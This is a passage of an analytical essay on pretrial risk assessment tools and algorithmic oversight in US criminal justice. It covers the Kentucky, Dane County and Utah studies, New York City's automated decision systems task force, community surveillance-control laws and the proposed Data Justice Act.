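Repairing or banning the scores matters most if they change what judges do, but field studies have mostly found small effects. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law significantly changed how judges set bail but raised releases only slightly, and judges later returned towards their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Once Stevenson allowed for different trends across regions, the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

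A randomised trial in Dane County provided stronger evidence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the PSA printout if the last digit was even. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and about 75 per cent when they had. With the scores, they imposed cash bail slightly more often where the PSA recommended it and slightly less often where it didn't, so the overall rate barely changed: it was 25.2 per cent without the scores and 25.6 per cent with them.

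The scores did not significantly change how often judges made mistakes, either overall or among white or non-white defendants. The researchers presented these interim data to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final results.

Judges can also reintroduce bias when they overrule a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, in which judges' departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. They also discuss a 2025 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict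 misconduct. Whether defendants are better off with a judge than with a score seems to depend a good deal on the judge.

The largest recent trial found a clearer effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. Judges who saw the PSA released 23.6 per cent of people without cash bail, compared with 18.3 per cent for judges who did not. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs the outcomes. The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the scores, but for some weightings the results are inconclusive.

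The Utah judges were also much harsher than the tool. The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of people there. In Dane County, it recommended cash bail more often than the judges imposed it. The recommendations depend partly on rules that each jurisdiction writes, so a court that adopts the PSA cannot tell from either trial whether the tool will be more lenient than its own judges.

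## What became of the essay's remedies, and what has Southerland proposed since?

The most concrete remedy in Southerland's essay was the algorithmic impact assessment, an idea he took from the AI Now Institute. Reisman and three colleagues set out the full version in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, which AI Now published in the same month as the essay. It resembles environmental review, in which an agency has to study the likely harm of a project and publish its findings before going ahead. An agency would go through five stages:

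1. It publishes its definition of an automated decision system, so that people can see what the definition leaves out.
2. It assesses each system that it uses or wants to use for bias and other possible harm.
3. It arranges for outside researchers to examine the system, including after it is in use.
4. It discloses all this before acquiring a new system, and invites public comment.
5. If it fails to deal with a serious problem, people can challenge the assessment or the system itself.

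Southerland's four elements (a list of algorithms, access for auditors, expertise within agencies and a chance for the public to object) correspond to the goals of AI Now's proposal. They leave out the proposal's timing, which may matter more than any of them, because a court that has already bought a risk assessment tool and trained its staff will find it hard to give the tool up. Like the essay, the proposal sets no limit on error or racial disparity, so the outcome of a challenge would depend heavily on who heard it.

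### New York City's task force

New York City had considered a more drastic measure the year before. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history published by AI Now. The bill would also have let members of the public test the systems. City officials objected that this would create security risks and let people game the systems.

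A later draft included requirements for a list of systems and a plan for releasing technical information. By December the council had dropped those too. The bill it passed 47 to 0, which became Local Law 49 of 2018, only created a task force to make recommendations. Even access to the source code would not have answered Southerland's main question. People might learn the weights by reading the code for a weighted sum, but they could not learn from it whether the police who made the underlying arrests treated people equally.

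Mayor Bill de Blasio named Southerland to the task force on 16 May 2018, five weeks after the essay appeared. The announcement, *Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems* (New York City Office of the Mayor, 2018), also lists Meredith Whittaker of AI Now as a member. The police department and other city agencies had seats too.

The task force struggled from the start. Local Law 49 defined an automated decision system as any computerised algorithm that makes decisions or helps to make them, which could include a spreadsheet that adds up a column. In April 2019, eleven months after the members were appointed, the chairs told the council that the group still had not agreed on a definition. The members also had not reviewed any of the systems the city used, although those from outside government had repeatedly asked to. The city did not plan to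 give them a list of those systems. AI Now then published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) issued its report that November. By then members had reviewed four examples, one each from the police, fire, education and transport departments. The main recommendation was a central office to write guidelines for agencies. Compared with the essay's four elements, the recommendations look like this:

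| Element in Southerland's essay | Task force's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Agencies list their algorithms | Agencies report on their highest-priority systems and publish what the law allows |
| Independent auditors get access | Agencies may bring in outside experts for parts of an assessment |
| Agencies build their own expertise | The city provides staff, money, training and central advice |
| The public can dispute how agencies use the tools | The city opens an online portal for questions and comments, and agencies cover automated systems in their existing complaint procedures |

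Only the demand for expertise remained intact, and it was the only one that took no control away from officials. Some members wanted the central office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, and the report included only what everyone could accept. The law did not require the city to follow any of the report's recommendations.

The task force recommended that agencies check their systems for differences between groups in outcomes and errors. That covers more than Southerland's essay, which mentioned only false positives. But the task force left the central office to work out which differences were unjustifiable.

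Southerland's views on this are hard to establish. The official report describes disagreements among "some members" without naming them. Whittaker endorsed Richardson's history, but Southerland is not on its list of endorsers. Richardson records that in June 2019 Southerland and a co-chair met tenants from Atlantic Plaza Towers, whose landlord wanted to install face recognition at the entrance. The task force could do little for them because its mandate covered only systems used by city agencies.

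Richardson wrote before the official report came out, so her criticism concerns the process. She found that the city had failed to list the community meetings on the task force's website, and that a public forum ended half an hour early without explanation. AI Now was not a neutral observer, since its co-founder sat on the task force. But the official report supports AI Now's central complaint, because the task force reviewed four systems in 18 months, which is very little for a body advising on all the city's systems.

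On the day the report came out, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. A week later, council member Peter Koo introduced the bill that became Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used. The POST Act, a separate law from 2020, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. New Yorkers therefore get much of the information the task force's members had asked for. But the annual reports cover tools already in use, while AI Now wanted the public to hear about them before an agency bought them.

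### From eradicating racism to accounting for it

In 2018 Southerland wanted eradicating racism to be the ultimate goal of any tool, but three years later he had given up that goal. In *The Intersection of Race and Algorithmic Tools in the Criminal Legal System*, Southerland (2021) adopts the legal scholar Derrick Bell's view that racial equality is not a realistic goal in the United States, because racial patterns adapt after each victory. He asks designers and officials to account for racism instead of trying to solve it.

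The article is bleaker than the essay, but its proposal is easier to check. Nobody could show that a bail tool was helping to eradicate racism, but a developer could at least show how a tool accounted for unequal policing in its data, for example by adjusting the arrest counts, which is one of the article's suggestions.

The article's most demanding proposal would require the people who build and use a tool to prove that it does not perpetuate racial harm, whatever their intentions. This would help defendants, who often can't see how a tool weighs its factors and so have little chance of proving bias. But the proposal's effect depends largely on what counts as harm. If harm means any racial difference in errors or predictive value, every imperfect tool will fail wherever rearrest rates differ by race, and the requirement amounts to a ban. If developers may choose one standard and defend it,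 some tools could pass.

Southerland also proposes using the same methods to look for bias in officials' decisions. The study of New York bail judges by Kleinberg and his colleagues suggests that this is feasible, since it used a model to identify the kinds of defendants whom judges misjudged. Southerland also recommends giving qualitative accounts more weight than quantitative data, so that courts treat people as individuals. This seems hard to reconcile with the burden of proof, because a developer could hardly show that a tool was fair to a whole group without statistics.

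NYU Law's summary of the article includes two more of his proposals. Governments could require algorithmic impact assessments, a remedy he kept from 2018, and cities could respond to predicted crime "hot spots" with support and investment rather than more police. The second proposal would weaken the feedback loop directly, because sending a youth worker to a street does not add arrests to the data.

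These proposals share what Southerland calls a "pragmatic abolitionist ethos". He does not expect the criminal legal system to disappear soon and thinks the tools are unlikely to be abolished immediately. He wants governments to move money gradually from policing and prisons into health, education and welfare, and to use the tools where they help with that. The essay already made decarceration a condition for using the tools, but the article goes further, with a radically different system as its aim.

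*Racializing Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that repairing the tools and abolishing them both legitimise the way race structures society. The objection seems to apply to Southerland's position, which combines repair with eventual abolition, although he also starts from a theory of racism rather than from the technology.

### Community control of police surveillance

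Southerland next examined who decides whether police may have a tool at all. More than 20 American jurisdictions have passed laws based on the Community Control Over Police Surveillance model, which came out of a campaign that began in 2016. These laws give city councils oversight of the surveillance technology that police acquire and use, and a few also set up a community body to advise the council. *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Southerland's draft of an article that the *UCLA Law Review* published in 2023, looks at how the laws have worked in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco.

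He finds two benefits, transparency and a route to limits or bans. In Seattle, a member of the advisory group learned from the required disclosures that the transport department was tracking people and cars through their WiFi signals. The city also reprimanded a detective for using Clearview AI's face recognition software without approval, and campaigners later won a ban on government use of face recognition across the surrounding county.

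The Clearview case is weaker evidence for the law than it first appears, because a resident uncovered it through a public records request, not through the law's own reporting. The law did make the detective's conduct a clear violation, which campaigners could cite. Southerland acknowledges that nobody can know what would have happened without the law.

He concedes several shortcomings:

- **Power and capacity.** Advisory bodies can lack the authority and resources to make police comply. Oakland's commission began reviewing automated licence plate readers in March 2019 and was still doing so in early 2021.
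- **Representation.** San Francisco's advisory board had eight members, and only one came from outside city government.
- **Rubber-stamping.** Police can complete the required steps and then cite them as proof that the community approved.

Apart from bans on particular technologies, he finds little evidence that the laws have been central in stopping police surveillance.

In Vice's *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, abolitionists argue that oversight laws entrench surveillance and divert effort from fighting it. They also complain that the ACLU's Los Angeles office worked on a prototype of these laws with the city's police in 2015 without consulting the people whom surveillance had harmed. Southerland accepts much of this critique but still wants to use the laws. He calls them a potential "ratchet", meaning that each disclosure or restriction could help campaigners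 win the next. He would also amend them and bring in institutions that share the interests of the people under surveillance.

Seattle's county-wide ban fits this theory, but it is only one case. Southerland's evidence supports the claim that the laws can help an organised campaign, but not that they achieve much without one.

### The Data Justice Act

In his 2018 essay, Southerland accepted that police would collect data and asked users of the tools to correct for its bias. *The Data Justice Act* (Resheff, Witt and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the collection itself. Southerland is one of the report's six authors, but two of the others, Elizabeth Daniel Vasquez and Maneka Sinha, wrote the original text of the model bill at its centre more than three years earlier.

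The bill would make people the owners of their personal data. Each act of collection would have to be necessary, specific and proportionate to a lawful purpose. An agency could not reuse the data for another purpose or train a model on it unless a law specifically authorised that use. Agencies would have to destroy models built on unlawfully taken data.

These rules would cover simple risk scores as well as complex software. The bill defines a "learning model" as any analysis, "whether digital or human", developed from personal data, so a paper checklist would count if its points came from arrest records. The rules would also have blocked much of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which kept counting arrests after an acquittal. The bill is inconsistent about what happens to data after an acquittal. One section requires the government to destroy it, while another requires the government to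 seal a single copy in the municipal archives.

The bill would require public notice, independent validation and approval by an independent oversight body before police could acquire or use a surveillance technology, including predictive policing software. The validator could have no financial or institutional interest in the technology. Resheff and colleagues want the validation results to include false positive and false negative rates and any differences between demographic groups. They also want people from heavily policed communities to have real decision-making power on the oversight body.

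This fills two of the gaps in the essay, which named neither a test nor anyone to apply it. But the bill refers to accuracy and bias standards "established by law" without setting them, so legislators would still have to decide how much disparity to allow. It also doesn't say who should sit on the oversight body, although Southerland's study of San Francisco shows how much that matters.

Under the bill, people could contest an algorithm's training data, especially where it reflects discriminatory policing, along with its logic and error rates. The bill would also prohibit decisions with legal consequences "based on automated processing". It is unclear whether that would stop a judge from consulting a pretrial score, because the bill requires human review of algorithmic determinations, and judges who use the PSA already make the final decision themselves.

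The case for all this relies partly on research into feedback loops, which Resheff and colleagues overstate. They write that tiny differences in initial enforcement can send nearly all patrols to one neighbourhood even when crime rates are identical, and they cite a model by Ensign and colleagues. In that model, patrols are certain to end up in a single area only when crime rates differ.

### Objections to limiting data

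The strongest objection is that the limits would make crimes harder to solve. Police sometimes identify a suspect by searching records from an unrelated case, and the bill would forbid this unless a law specifically allowed it. Resheff and colleagues reply that oversight improves safety by reducing errors and keeping public trust, and that data essential to investigations would remain available. As an example of the harm errors can do, they cite Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after face recognition software misidentified him. But their reply covers only the benefits of oversight and does not estimate how many cases would go unsolved.

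A related objection is that surveillance also clears innocent people. The report acknowledges this but argues that occasional exonerations do not justify collecting data on the present scale. The bill would preserve some of this benefit by letting people obtain copies of their own data, but a defendant's alibi may depend on data about someone else.

Others object to treating data as property at all. The report cites a 2019 article by Cameron Kerry and John Morris of the Brookings Institution, who argued that ownership is the wrong way to protect privacy. Resheff and colleagues respond that property law offers strong, enforceable protection against the government. Most of the bill's restrictions could work without the ownership claim, so a legislature that rejected the claim could still pass them.

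The limits could also make police bias harder to prove. Southerland's figures for New York came from police records of stops, most of which led to no further action. Under the bill, agencies would have to seal records when a case ended without charges, often within 90 days, and delete any other copies, even those with names removed. Read literally, this could leave a future court without the kind of data that exposed the city's stop-and-frisk programme. It would also hinder Southerland's proposal to use statistical tools to examine officials. A legislature could avoid this by specifically authorising a database for civil rights audits, but the model bill does not include one.

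### Lawsuits after the federal retreat

Anyone harmed by a violation of the bill could sue for damages or a court order. Resheff and colleagues also say the bill explicitly allows class actions, but the text in their appendix does not mention them.

A right to sue matters more now that the federal government has largely abandoned the disparate impact rule. Under that rule, a practice can be unlawful if it harms one racial group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The Justice Department relied partly on the rule when it found in 2015 that Ferguson had broken the law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority (Executive Order 14281). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers police departments and courts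 that receive federal money.

The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the federal government. Losing the regulations matters most in cases where a tool produces unequal results that nobody intended, the kind Southerland described in 2018. A claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause requires proof of discriminatory intent, and someone who trains a model on biased arrests may have no such intent.

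The Data Justice Act would avoid this problem, because a plaintiff would only have to show that an agency had broken one of the Act's rules, such as by using a tool without validating it. But a state or city would have to pass it first. The report invites legislators to adopt only the parts that suit them, and a provision that exposes their own government to damages may be among the first they leave out.
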